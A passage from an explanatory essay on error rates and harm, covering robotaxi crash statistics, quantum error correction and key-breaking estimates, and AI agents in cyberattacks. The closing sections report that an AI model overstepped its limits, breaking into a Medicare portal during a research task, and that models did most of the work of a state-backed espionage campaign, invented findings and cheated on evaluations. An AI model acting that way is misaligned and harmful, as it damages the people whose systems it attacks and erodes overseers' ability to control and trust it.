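| 2018 | 1,272,000 | 114 | about 11,200 |
| 2020 | 629,000 | 21 | about 29,900 |
| 2021 | 2,326,000 | 292 | about 8,000 |

It was clear from the first row that driverless taxis were not about to arrive. The trend is much harder to interpret. Waymo's cars appear to have become almost four times worse between 2020 and 2021, but Waymo was also doing more of its testing in the crowded streets of San Francisco. A company could improve its score by choosing easy roads. It could also tell its safety drivers to wait longer before stepping in, but that would have made the tests more dangerous.

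The count also mixed serious errors with trivial ones. To separate them, developers simulated what the car would have done if nobody had intervened. For the first period, Google concluded that the car would have hit something in 13 of the 341 cases, or about once every 33,000 miles. That was still far worse than the rate for human drivers, who had about one reported crash every 526,000 miles.

### Why the last errors took longest

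Common faults show up early in testing and rare ones late, as in Duane's model of reliability growth. Self-driving cars face a great many dangerous situations that are each rare. Google's cars drove about 1.3 million miles on their own between 2009 and 2015. If a dangerous situation arises once in a million miles, the whole fleet would have encountered it about once in those six years, and its engineers could hardly have known whether the cars could now handle it.

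Other people's behaviour also makes self-driving difficult. *What happened to self driving cars* (2021), a post on the computer science blog Computational Complexity, points to the silent signals drivers and pedestrians use to settle who goes first. It also argues that if a car always stops for anyone who runs in front of it, some people will do so.

The standard that self-driving cars had to meet was also very high. American drivers kill many people in total but very few per mile. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven, or about one every 92 million miles. Someone who drove 12,000 miles a year would take more than 7,000 years to cover that distance.

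A death rate this low is hard to match and even harder to measure. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to go to prove themselves. Let r be the number of deaths per mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then

(1 − r)^n

which is the formula for a chained task, with each mile as a step. Suppose the cars are exactly as deadly as human drivers, so that r is 1.09 per 100 million. To be 95% confident that they are no worse than this, a tester needs a run so long that such cars would have only a 5% chance of completing it without a death:

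n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r) ≈ 3.00 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

It would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour to show that they kill people no more often than human drivers do, even if they caused no deaths in that time. By the same method, a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, testers would need about 11 billion miles, or 500 years with the same hundred cars, to have a good chance of showing it. Injuries are much easier to measure because they are more frequent, with 77 reported for every 100 million miles. Under four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do.

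The calculation assumes that neither the car nor its use changes. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability specialist, who defends the conclusion but states this assumption plainly. Developers change their software all the time, so some of the miles were driven with software that has since been replaced. Kalra and Paddock concluded that road tests alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale, and that simulations and small pilot schemes would have to supplement them.

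### Tempe and San Francisco

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and each time the classification changed, it began predicting her path from scratch. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. They had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while the computer was driving, and the safety driver was looking at a phone.

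Uber had driven roughly three million test miles by then. Cars as safe as the average human driver would have had about a 3% chance of killing somebody in that distance, so the death is some evidence that Uber's cars were worse, though one death can't show by how much. At the same rate, cars driving the three trillion miles that Americans drive each year would have killed about a million people, but nobody would have allowed such dangerous cars to be used that widely. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests in the state, and Uber stopped testing on public roads everywhere for nine months. Toyota and Nvidia, which had hurt no one, also paused their tests. Uber sold its self-driving business in 2020.

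The second accident happened as robotaxis were spreading. In August 2023 California allowed Waymo and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but hit her before it stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

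Pulling over is usually right after a collision, but a programmer might never think of the case where someone is under the car. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, partly because, according to the state, the company had misrepresented what happened. Cruise then took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis, after spending more than $10 billion. Apple had given up on its self-driving car earlier that year. Meyer (2024), in *How Waymo outlasted the competition and made robo-taxis a real business*, calls the contest an endurance race.

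### Waymo in 2026

Waymo kept going, and by September 2026 it was offering rides in 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports from state data that Waymo gave more than 1.5 million driverless rides in California that month, about 51,000 a day.

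By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo compares their crashes with those that human drivers would have had over the same distance:

| Type of crash | Reduction | Crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 |
| Any reported injury | 82% | 841 |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 82% | 357 |

The first row implies about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. The figures include crashes that were someone else's fault, and a robotaxi has limited ability to avoid being hit from behind.

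Waymo takes its own crash data from the reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The data for human drivers come from police reports in the same areas. Waymo's analysts leave out freeways and give more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. They also raise the count of injury crashes for human drivers, because people fail to report about a third of them.

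The analysts couldn't adjust the comparison for the time of day, although driving late at night is more dangerous, and the cities have hardly any snow. Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half their miles in California, so there are fewer people in them to injure. But this can't explain much of the difference, because the count includes people outside the car, and the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large. The benchmark also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, and old cars, so it is an easier test than a sober driver in a new car would be. A study of insurance claims by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared Waymo's cars with recent human-driven models and still found 90% fewer claims for bodily injury.

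The journalist Andrew Hawkins reports that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete. The best outside check is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. It covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers excluded minor crashes that an ordinary driver would not have reported to the police, which required a good deal of judgement. They found 68% fewer crashes than for human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The injury figure is almost exactly the same as Waymo's own.

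The results for single cities agree less well. In San Francisco, IIHS found only 35% fewer crashes than for human drivers, while Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes. The two figures cover different kinds of crash and different periods, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the choice of benchmark matters a lot there. In Austin, IIHS found slightly more crashes than for human drivers, though the sample was small.

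It is still too early to compare deaths between Waymo and human drivers. *Driverless Cars and Human Error* (Defant, 2026) quotes NHTSA's 2024 national rate of 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would average about three deaths over the distance Waymo had covered, too few to establish a difference. Waymo therefore counts deaths together with serious injuries. Its mileage was close to the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, but those miles were not free of deaths, which RAND's method counts regardless of who caused them. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stationary vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died.

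The cars also still make mistakes that few human drivers would. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after Texas officials recorded at least 19 times its cars illegally passed stopped school buses, according to *A San Francisco woman just gave birth in a Waymo robotaxi* (Har, 2025). The following month one of its cars struck a child near a school in California, and NHTSA opened an investigation. In May 2026 Waymo pulled back from freeway driving after several safety incidents, as Brooks notes in a review of his own forecasts.

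### A bet from 2010

Timothy B. Lee had been sceptical long before the minivan order. In 2010 his friend Ryan Avent predicted that his infant daughter would never need to learn to drive. *A Bet* (Lee, 2010) sets out the terms of their $500 bet. Lee would win if, on her 16th birthday in 2026, a person without a licence could not legally get into a self-driving car in Washington, D.C., give it an address in Philadelphia, take a nap and wake up there. The car had to be on general sale or for hire, and no human could help guide it, either on board or remotely.

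Lee gave four reasons for his confidence. The cars could not yet cope with difficult situations such as fog and ice. Products for the public take much longer to build than prototypes, especially when a fault can kill. Juries would punish a rich manufacturer for a crash even if its cars were safer than human drivers on average. Regulators would be even more timid, because people fear unfamiliar ways of dying more than familiar ones. He thought 16 years might be enough to overcome either the technical or the legal obstacles, but that lawmakers would not start until the engineers had nearly finished.

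Lee won the bet when it came due in March 2026, as he mentions in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The terms were strict, and Avent would have had a much better chance if the bet had been about a self-driving taxi ride across Phoenix. Lee had never thought the errors were permanent. In the comments under his 2010 post, he guessed that software might match human drivers sometime in the 2020s.

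According to the summary of an episode of his podcast, *AI Summer*, he was right for the wrong reasons. He had expected regulation to be a major obstacle, but practical logistics and a long tail of unusual situations mattered more. The law was also an obstacle on the route he chose. In mid-2026 Washington was still arguing over a bill to allow fully driverless taxis, and Uber was lobbying against it, according to the newsletter Ride AI.

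### Why the cars did little harm

Unusual situations delay a launch only if somebody insists on dealing with them first. The Air Force sent the Predator to war knowing that it couldn't cope with ice. A car company in 2016 could similarly have launched software that failed once every few thousand miles, and the software would have killed a great many people. In the earlier formula for danger, the error rate (e) and the harm done by each failure (F) were both high for self-driving cars, but total harm stayed low because the number of uses (N) was tiny.

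Firms, regulators and the public helped keep the harm from self-driving cars very small. A company that hurt somebody could lose its permits and billions of dollars, as Cruise did, so most developers kept a safety driver on board for years. The public was quick to notice failures. Computational Complexity observes that any death caused by a self-driving car is major news, while nobody hears about the people human drivers kill in the meantime. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that the backlash from a crash might stop the industry altogether.

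This caution may have led to some deaths as well as prevented others. More than 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024, and the same RAND article suggests that if imperfect self-driving cars were introduced earlier, they might improve faster and prevent more deaths overall. But that argument is about cars that are already nearly as safe as human drivers, and in 2018 nobody could show that any self-driving car was that safe.

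The harm assumption therefore held for driverless cars, but only because other people acted on the errors. They could act because crashes are public, the maker is easy to identify, and the victims live in the same places as the regulators. Carmakers met much less resistance when a human stayed legally responsible. They sold millions of cars with partial automation that a driver must supervise, and many drivers trusted it too much.

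Regulators also need to know the error rate before they can act on it. California acted against Cruise only after it saw the full video of the accident. IIHS notes that Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage but its competitors do not, so nobody outside those competitors can calculate their crash rates per mile.

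## Quantum computers and encryption

A few uncorrected errors usually ruin a quantum computer's whole code-breaking calculation. Code-breaking therefore has no partly working stage like that of self-driving cars, which could handle most ordinary streets years before anyone let them drive alone. The mathematician Peter Shor worked out the code-breaking method in 1994. As of December 2026, no one is publicly known to have used it to break a key that protects real data, and errors are the main reason.

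### How a quantum computer could break a key

Much of the security of the internet depends on public-key encryption. Each user publishes one key, which anybody can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a private key that decrypts it. The private key stays secret because the two are linked by a problem that is easy in one direction and very hard in reverse, as Alice & Bob's *Our estimate for factoring RSA-2048 with cat qubits* (2026) explains. (Alice & Bob is a French company that builds quantum computers.)

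In RSA-2048, a common version of RSA encryption, the easy direction is multiplying two large prime numbers. The product has up to 617 digits, according to *A Quantum Computer Could Crack Major Internet Encryption in Just 3 Days* (Farkas, 2026), and anyone who can split it back into the two primes can break the key. Elliptic-curve encryption relies on a different problem and has much shorter keys. Its uses include web traffic, software updates, encrypted messages and Bitcoin, according to *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly from Google.

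Shor's method turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. For example, the powers of 2 leave remainders of 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8, 1 and so on when divided by 15, a pattern with a period of 4. Raising 2 to half that period gives 4, and subtracting and adding 1 gives 3 and 5, the factors of 15. For a 617-digit number, the period is far too long for an ordinary computer to find.

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1, so a set of qubits can represent a huge number of powers at once. Reading the qubits directly would give only one of these powers at random. Shor's algorithm first makes the possibilities interfere like waves, so that most of the useless answers cancel and the reading gives a clue to the period with which the powers repeat. A similar method works on elliptic curves.

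Heat, vibration and imperfect controls disturb qubits, and good machines make an error in roughly one operation in 1,000. Shor's algorithm is a chained task, so an error in one operation can ruin the result. At that error rate, the chance of getting through 1,000 operations without an error is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, and for 10,000 operations it is about 0.005%. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that breaking RSA-2048 takes billions of operations.

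Running the algorithm repeatedly can't overcome the errors in a computation that long. An attacker can easily check an answer by multiplying the factors, so they could keep trying until one was right. But the probability of completing a billion operations without an error has more than 434,000 zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

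The mathematician John von Neumann studied the same difficulty in ordinary computers, whose parts were then unreliable. In 1956 he proved that engineers can build a reliable machine from unreliable parts, provided the parts do not fail too often.

His basic tool was the majority vote. If three copies of a part each fail 1% of the time, independently, then at least two fail together only about 0.03% of the time. But the device that counts the votes can also fail. Suppose it does so with probability ε, and each of its three inputs is wrong with probability η. Its output is then wrong with probability

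ε + (1 − 2ε) × (3η² − 2η³)

If ε is 1%, repeated rounds of voting hold the error at just over 1%, however long the computation runs. If ε is more than one in six, every round loses information until the output is no better than a coin toss. A designer can make the whole machine as reliable as desired by carrying each signal on a large bundle of wires and voting at every stage.

To correct errors, quantum engineers spread one *logical* qubit over many *physical* qubits and repeatedly check whether groups of neighbours are consistent with one another. Majority voting among copies won't work, because an unknown quantum state can't be copied and reading it destroys it. The consistency checks reveal where errors have happened without revealing the data, and an ordinary computer, called a decoder, works out the most likely correction.

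Physicists invented quantum error correction in 1995 and proved the *threshold theorem* a year later, as *Surface code quantum error correction incorporating accurate error propagation* (2010) recounts. Under the theorem, a quantum computation of any length can be as reliable as desired if every component's error rate is below a fixed threshold. The extra qubits used to correct errors also introduce errors. Below the threshold, they correct more errors than they introduce. Above it, encoding is "self defeating", according to *Quantum Error Correction* (2019), an introductory guide.

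For many codes the logical error rate is roughly proportional to

(p / p_th)^((d + 1)/2)

Here p is the physical error rate, p_th is the threshold and d is the *code distance*, the smallest number of single-qubit errors that can corrupt the data without any check noticing. The exponent is the number of errors that must coincide to fool the decoder. For the surface code, a widely used design on a flat grid, the simulations in *Fault-tolerant thresholds for quantum error correction with the surface code* (2013) put the threshold between about 0.5% and 1.1%. If it is 1%, the formula gives these values:

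| Code distance | p = 1.2% | p = 0.8% | p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| 11 | 3.0 | 0.26 | 0.000001 |
| 25 | 10.7 | 0.055 | 10^−13 |

At a physical error rate of 1.2%, a larger code makes the logical qubit less reliable, so adding qubits doesn't help. If the error rate falls by a third, to 0.8%, a larger code makes the logical qubit more reliable, but it takes many qubits. Reaching a logical error rate of 10^−13 then requires a code distance of 269, and because a surface code of distance d uses about 2d² physical qubits, each logical qubit would need around 145,000 of them. At a physical error rate of 0.1%, it would need about 1,250. Cutting the physical error rate eightfold therefore reduces the number of physical qubits needed by a factor of more than 100.

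More detailed simulations show the same pattern. In *Lattice surgery for near-term experimental logical qubit entanglement creation in planar architectures* (2026), each increase of two in the code distance cut logical errors by only 4 to 12% when noise was just below the threshold, but by 30 to 50% when noise was about a quarter lower.

### Crossing the threshold

*Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Google Quantum AI and collaborators, 2024) showed quantum error correction working on a real chip. The largest logical qubit used 101 physical qubits at distance 7 and had an error rate of 0.143% per cycle of checks. Each increase of two in the distance cut the error rate by a factor of 2.14.

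That experiment only stored information, and calculating with logical qubits is harder. *Surface code logical operations on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026) tested three basic operations and then simulated them on larger codes. At present error rates, the operations were still close to the threshold, but with physical errors halved in the simulation, all three improved clearly as the code distance increased.

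In July 2026 IBM and the University of Chicago announced a calculation on logical circuits that the leading methods could not simulate on ordinary computers. It used 70 logical qubits, and encoding cut the effective error rate to about a tenth of the physical rate (Rojas, 2026, *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes*). The circuit had 2,415 two-qubit operations and 468 T gates, a more difficult kind of operation, which is still very far from billions.

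In October, the company Quantinuum achieved the lowest error rate on its Helios machine, which uses electrically charged atoms as qubits. Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, report a logical error rate of 0.0005% per cycle at distance 7, with 73 physical qubits. Each increase in distance cut errors about twelvefold. The logical error rate was nearly 300 times lower than the rate Google achieved two years earlier on a different type of machine.

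The suppression factor matters even more than the error rate. Suppose that an attack needs a logical error rate of 10^−15 per cycle and that each machine's trend continues to larger codes, which nobody has yet shown. One logical qubit would then need about 13,000 physical qubits with Google's 2024 suppression factor and about 940 with Quantinuum's.

Lavasani and colleagues saw only 3 failures in 29,000 runs at distance 7, so the true failure rate could easily be half or nearly twice their estimate. They also did the decoding after the experiment, whereas a long calculation needs decoding to keep pace with it. In *Quantinuum Color Code on Helios*, Ivezic (2026) identifies speed as the remaining constraint. Babbush and colleagues estimate that basic operations on machines like Helios are 100 to 1,000 times slower than on superconducting chips like Google's, so an attack that takes five days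 on such a chip could take more than a year.

### The falling cost of an attack

While engineers improved the hardware, theorists reduced what an attack requires. Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million physical qubits. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million*, reduced that estimate about twentyfold under the same hardware assumptions, including a physical error rate of 0.1%.

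He saved qubits mainly by using approximate arithmetic and by storing idle logical qubits more densely. An active logical qubit in his design takes 1,352 physical qubits but an idle one takes only 430, and most logical qubits are idle at any moment. The whole machine needs about 898,000 physical qubits, which he rounds up to a million. It would run for about 12 hours at a time and need nine or ten runs.

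| Estimate | Key | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| Babbush and colleagues, 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | About 20 minutes |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | 29,588 | About an hour |

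The last two rows are not directly comparable with the others because they assume *cat qubits*, a design that suppresses one of the two main types of error in the hardware itself. Pappalardo and colleagues, most of whom work at Alice & Bob, assume that each cat qubit goes about 100 years without that error, which is far longer than anyone has measured. If it goes only an hour, their estimate for RSA-2048 rises to about 45,000 qubits. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) gives another estimate, for qubits made from single atoms.

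Gidney's figure is more conservative but still optimistic in assuming that every qubit on the chip works, as Ivezic (2026) points out in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates*. Existing machines have between hundreds and a few thousand physical qubits, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026), so they fall short of even the lowest estimates.

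### The case that noise will win

Some scientists doubt that anyone will ever build such a machine. Gil Kalai, a mathematician at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, has long argued that errors in a quantum computer will be strongly correlated, and that engineers will be unable to reduce noise enough for error correction to work. Correlated errors are a serious threat because the scaling formula assumes that several separate errors must coincide before a code fails. An event that hits many qubits at once can make a large code fail as easily as a small one.

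The physicist Mikhail Dyakonov objected in 2018 that describing 1,000 qubits takes about 2^1000, or 10^300, continuously varying numbers, far more than there are particles in the observable universe. He thought nobody could ever control that many numbers. He also doubted that real hardware could meet the threshold theorem's idealised mathematical assumptions.

Critics of Dyakonov usually reply that nobody has to control these numbers one by one, just as people can toss a thousand ordinary coins without controlling the probability of each of the 2^1000 possible outcomes. Error correction needs only local checks, and checking turns a small drift in a qubit into either no error or a definite one that the decoder can fix.

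Experiments can test Kalai's objection, and the results so far are mostly against it. Errors fell as the codes grew, on two very different kinds of hardware. In Quantinuum's data, each check's result was correlated only with the results of checks in the same cycle and in the cycles just before and after it.

But Google's team found rare bursts of correlated errors, about once an hour, in tests of simpler error-correcting codes at distances up to 29. If one burst were enough to ruin a calculation, a 12-hour run would have only an e^−12 chance, or about 1 in 160,000, of avoiding them all. Engineers therefore have to remove the bursts or design codes that survive them. A machine with a million qubits may well also have faults that don't appear in one with a hundred. Mosca and Piani (2024), in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023*, saw "no known fundamental barrier" to large machines, though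 there could still be one that nobody has discovered.

### When encryption could fall

The longest-running survey of experts comes from the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body. For the latest edition, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, Mosca and Piani questioned 26 specialists, who chose ranges for the chance of a code-breaking quantum computer within ten years. According to *Breaking Bitcoin Encryption Now 49% Likely Within 10 Years*, the low ends of those ranges averaged 28% and the high ends 49%. In Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024*, the figures were about 19% and 34%. The new edition appeared in March 2026, before the IBM and Quantinuum results.

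Other forecasts are earlier. In April 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said that hardware experts now expected such a machine by around 2029 (Ivezic, 2026, *Aaronson Warns*). Project Eleven, a company that works on protecting cryptocurrencies from quantum attack, gives 2033 as its baseline date. Shaw predicts in *Q-Day Accelerated Timeline Across Wider Attack Surface* that elliptic-curve keys will be vulnerable much sooner than RSA-2048. Many of these forecasters build quantum computers or sell protection against them, so they have some incentive to predict early dates.

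Messages that must stay secret for years are already at risk, because a spy agency can record them in encrypted form today and decrypt them once it has a suitable machine. On the survey's figures, a message recorded now has a 28% to 49% chance of becoming readable within ten years. Replacing the encryption later will not protect copies already made. The US National Security Agency is urging a faster change for this reason, according to EconoTimes' *NSA Warns Future Quantum Computers Could Break Widely Used Public-Key Cryptography*. New purchases for national security systems face a deadline of 1 January 2027.

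Replacements for the vulnerable encryption systems already exist and protect some internet traffic. However, Eddy (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI quantum findings put future encryption under scrutiny* that Anthropic's Claude found a theoretical quantum attack on two of these replacements in 2026. Gidney wants organisations to phase out the vulnerable systems after 2030 and ban them after 2035. He doesn't necessarily expect a quantum computer that can break them by 2030, but he would rather not rely on slow progress. Some property can't be moved to new keys. Babbush and colleagues count 1.7 million bitcoins whose public keys are permanently visible, and many of the owners have probably lost the private keys needed to move them.

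### The error rate as a warning

The assumption that an unreliable technology can do only limited harm has held for quantum computers for three decades, because breaking an encryption key takes a very long chain of steps, and a machine that often fails can't complete it even once. The error rate is therefore a much better guide to danger here than it was for the Predator or the night bombers.

But the danger doesn't rise in proportion as the error rate falls. Physical error rates of 1.2% and 5% are equally harmless to encryption, while the difference between 0.8% and 0.1% could decide whether anyone can afford to build a machine that breaks it. The estimated number of qubits needed for an attack can also fall while the hardware stays the same, as it did between 2019 and 2025. An observer therefore has to follow how quickly logical errors fall as error-correcting codes grow, how many qubits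 engineers can connect, and the latest estimate of how many an attack needs.

It would be a mistake to put off changing encryption until quantum computers can break small keys. Babbush and colleagues argue that progress comes "in discrete jumps", as engineers overcome one obstacle after another, and that a 256-bit elliptic-curve key may be broken soon after a 32-bit one. In their design, the number of logical qubits needed is proportional to the key's length, so breaking the 256-bit key takes only about eight times as many. They warn that by the time someone publicly breaks a 32-bit key, it may already be too late to change encryption safely.

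## Break-ins by AI agents

AI agents have broken into computer systems despite making many mistakes. Intruders can usually fail repeatedly and still get in, just as a burglar who tries thirty doors can succeed even if most are locked. By contrast, a single uncorrected error can ruin a quantum computer's attack on a cryptographic key.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected suspicious use of Claude Code, its tool for programmers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes this to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, in which the attackers stole private data and left themselves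 a way back in. Anthropic named no victims and gave no estimate of the damage.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work on its own. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign, such as whether to go ahead with an attack. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next stage.

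But Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported login details that did not work and presented public information as a critical discovery. The attackers therefore had to check everything it reported. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks.

Some security researchers doubted the 80 to 90% figure. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he refused to believe attackers could get these models to do things that nobody else could. The figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic does not explain how it measured Claude's share of the work. If it counted actions, Claude's share would be high almost automatically, since software acts much faster than people. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, so its data would miss any work the attackers did elsewhere. It also published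 no technical traces that other companies could compare with their own records. Anthropic first said that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, but a day after the announcement it corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

These are good reasons to treat the figure as rough, but they matter less for the harm assumption. Even if people did half the work, a model that invented passwords still helped spies get into several organisations.

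### Why the errors cost the attackers little

If "a handful" means four or five, the group failed against more than 80% of its targets, although Anthropic may have cut some attempts short by closing the accounts. Few businesses would buy a product that failed so often, but a spy agency can be satisfied with a few good sources. The earlier formula for repeated attempts gives a 96% chance of at least one success against 30 independent targets, even if the chance against each is only one in ten.

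Claude could also work on several targets at once, mostly with standard, freely available security tools, and the attackers lost little more than computing time when an attempt failed. Borella's imaginary nuclear plant is different because its owners would suffer from every serious mistake, while the attackers here gained from the successes and the failures hurt almost nobody.

Many of the errors were also easy to catch. The attackers could expose a false password by trying it. Suppose a person needs ten minutes to check each of Claude's reports, and three out of four are worthless. Each genuine finding then takes 40 minutes of human time, which still saves time if a skilled person would have needed several hours to produce it.

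Other errors were harder to catch. Someone has to know a subject fairly well to recognise that a supposed secret is public knowledge, and a government that acted on invented intelligence could make serious mistakes. Claude may also have missed weaknesses that a good human hacker would have found. The attackers would never have learned of those errors, but each would have lost them at most one of their 30 targets.

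The need for checking did limit the campaign's size. If every target required four to six human decisions, 30 targets required 120 to 180, which a small team could handle. At the same rate, 30,000 targets would have required at least 120,000 decisions. Claude's unreliability therefore partly protected the organisations that the group had no time to attack.

The attackers also risked discovery with every attempt. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because it was sustained, and that over the next ten days it banned the accounts it identified and notified victims. The company does not say whether failed attempts in particular led to the detection, or whether any of the targets had noticed the attack.

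This protection existed because the group used a model that ran on Anthropic's computers. No company is watching in the same way when attackers run an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download, on their own machines. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. It cautioned that open-weight models might not match the most recent jumps in capability as quickly.

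### Attacks without human help

The obstacle Anthropic described arises because an attack takes many steps. If a model invents the result of one step, the next may fail unless a person intervenes. AISI measures how far models get on their own in *cyber ranges*, which are simulated computer networks built for practice attacks. One range simulates a 32-step attack on a company, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Another simulates an attack on an industrial control system.

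Progress on the first range was slow at the start. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8 on the same computing budget and 16 on a budget ten times larger. Then AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, recorded the first complete attack. A month later AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview:

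| Model | 32-step company attack completed | Industrial attack completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 runs | Never |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 runs | Never |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 runs | None reported |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 runs | 3 of 10 runs |

If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need to get each one right 96.3% of the time to finish three runs in ten, and 98.4% of the time to finish six in ten. Reducing the error rate per step from 3.7% to 1.6% would therefore be enough to double the success rate. Real models can retry a failed step, so these percentages refer to each step's result after any retries.

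Ten runs are too few for a precise estimate. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from 7% to 65%, and six in ten with a rate from 26% to 88%. The two versions of Mythos Preview might therefore differ less on the company attack than the table suggests. But no earlier model had ever finished the company attack, and the newer version also completed another attack that none of its predecessors had.

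An attacker who can repeat the whole attack doesn't need a 60% success rate, because five independent runs at 30% give an 83% chance of at least one success. However, AISI's ranges have no active defenders, and the models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. The simulated attacker also starts with access to the network. Suppose each run succeeds 30% of the time, and defenders notice half of the failed runs and shut the attacker out permanently. The chance of ever succeeding is then about 46%, even with unlimited runs. AISI's results don't show how often real defenders would notice, and AISI says it cannot be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

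AISI also gives models shorter, separate problems, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in one program. No model could solve any of the expert-level problems before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time in April 2026. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released shortly after Anthropic detected the espionage campaign, could complete with 80% reliability tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. By May 2026, Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt. Six tasks is a small sample, and AISI had few timings of human experts for comparison. But AISI also limited the models' computing budget in these tests, which it says understates what they can do.

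In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and the next two models it tested were well ahead of even that trend. The assumption that present unreliability will persist would have been a poor guide here, although the figures date from May and come from tests on undefended systems.

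Models can now often get through a long attack despite their mistakes, with no person checking each result. These tests don't show that models have stopped making things up, because a run passes if the attack works, even if the model makes false reports along the way. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### The Medicare breach

No one had asked AI agents to carry out their best-known break-ins of 2026. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents released in parliament. The agent had already tried and failed to get unpublished data from another Australian health agency.

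The direct damage was small. The agent retrieved some unpublished data, read parts of the portal's internal files and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information, or that it had deleted anything. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the information "not particularly sensitive", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). The government closed the portal and moved its data to more secure systems. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reported that the incident might have compromised three other government systems. OpenAI acknowledged unauthorised access to more than one Australian government website in its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

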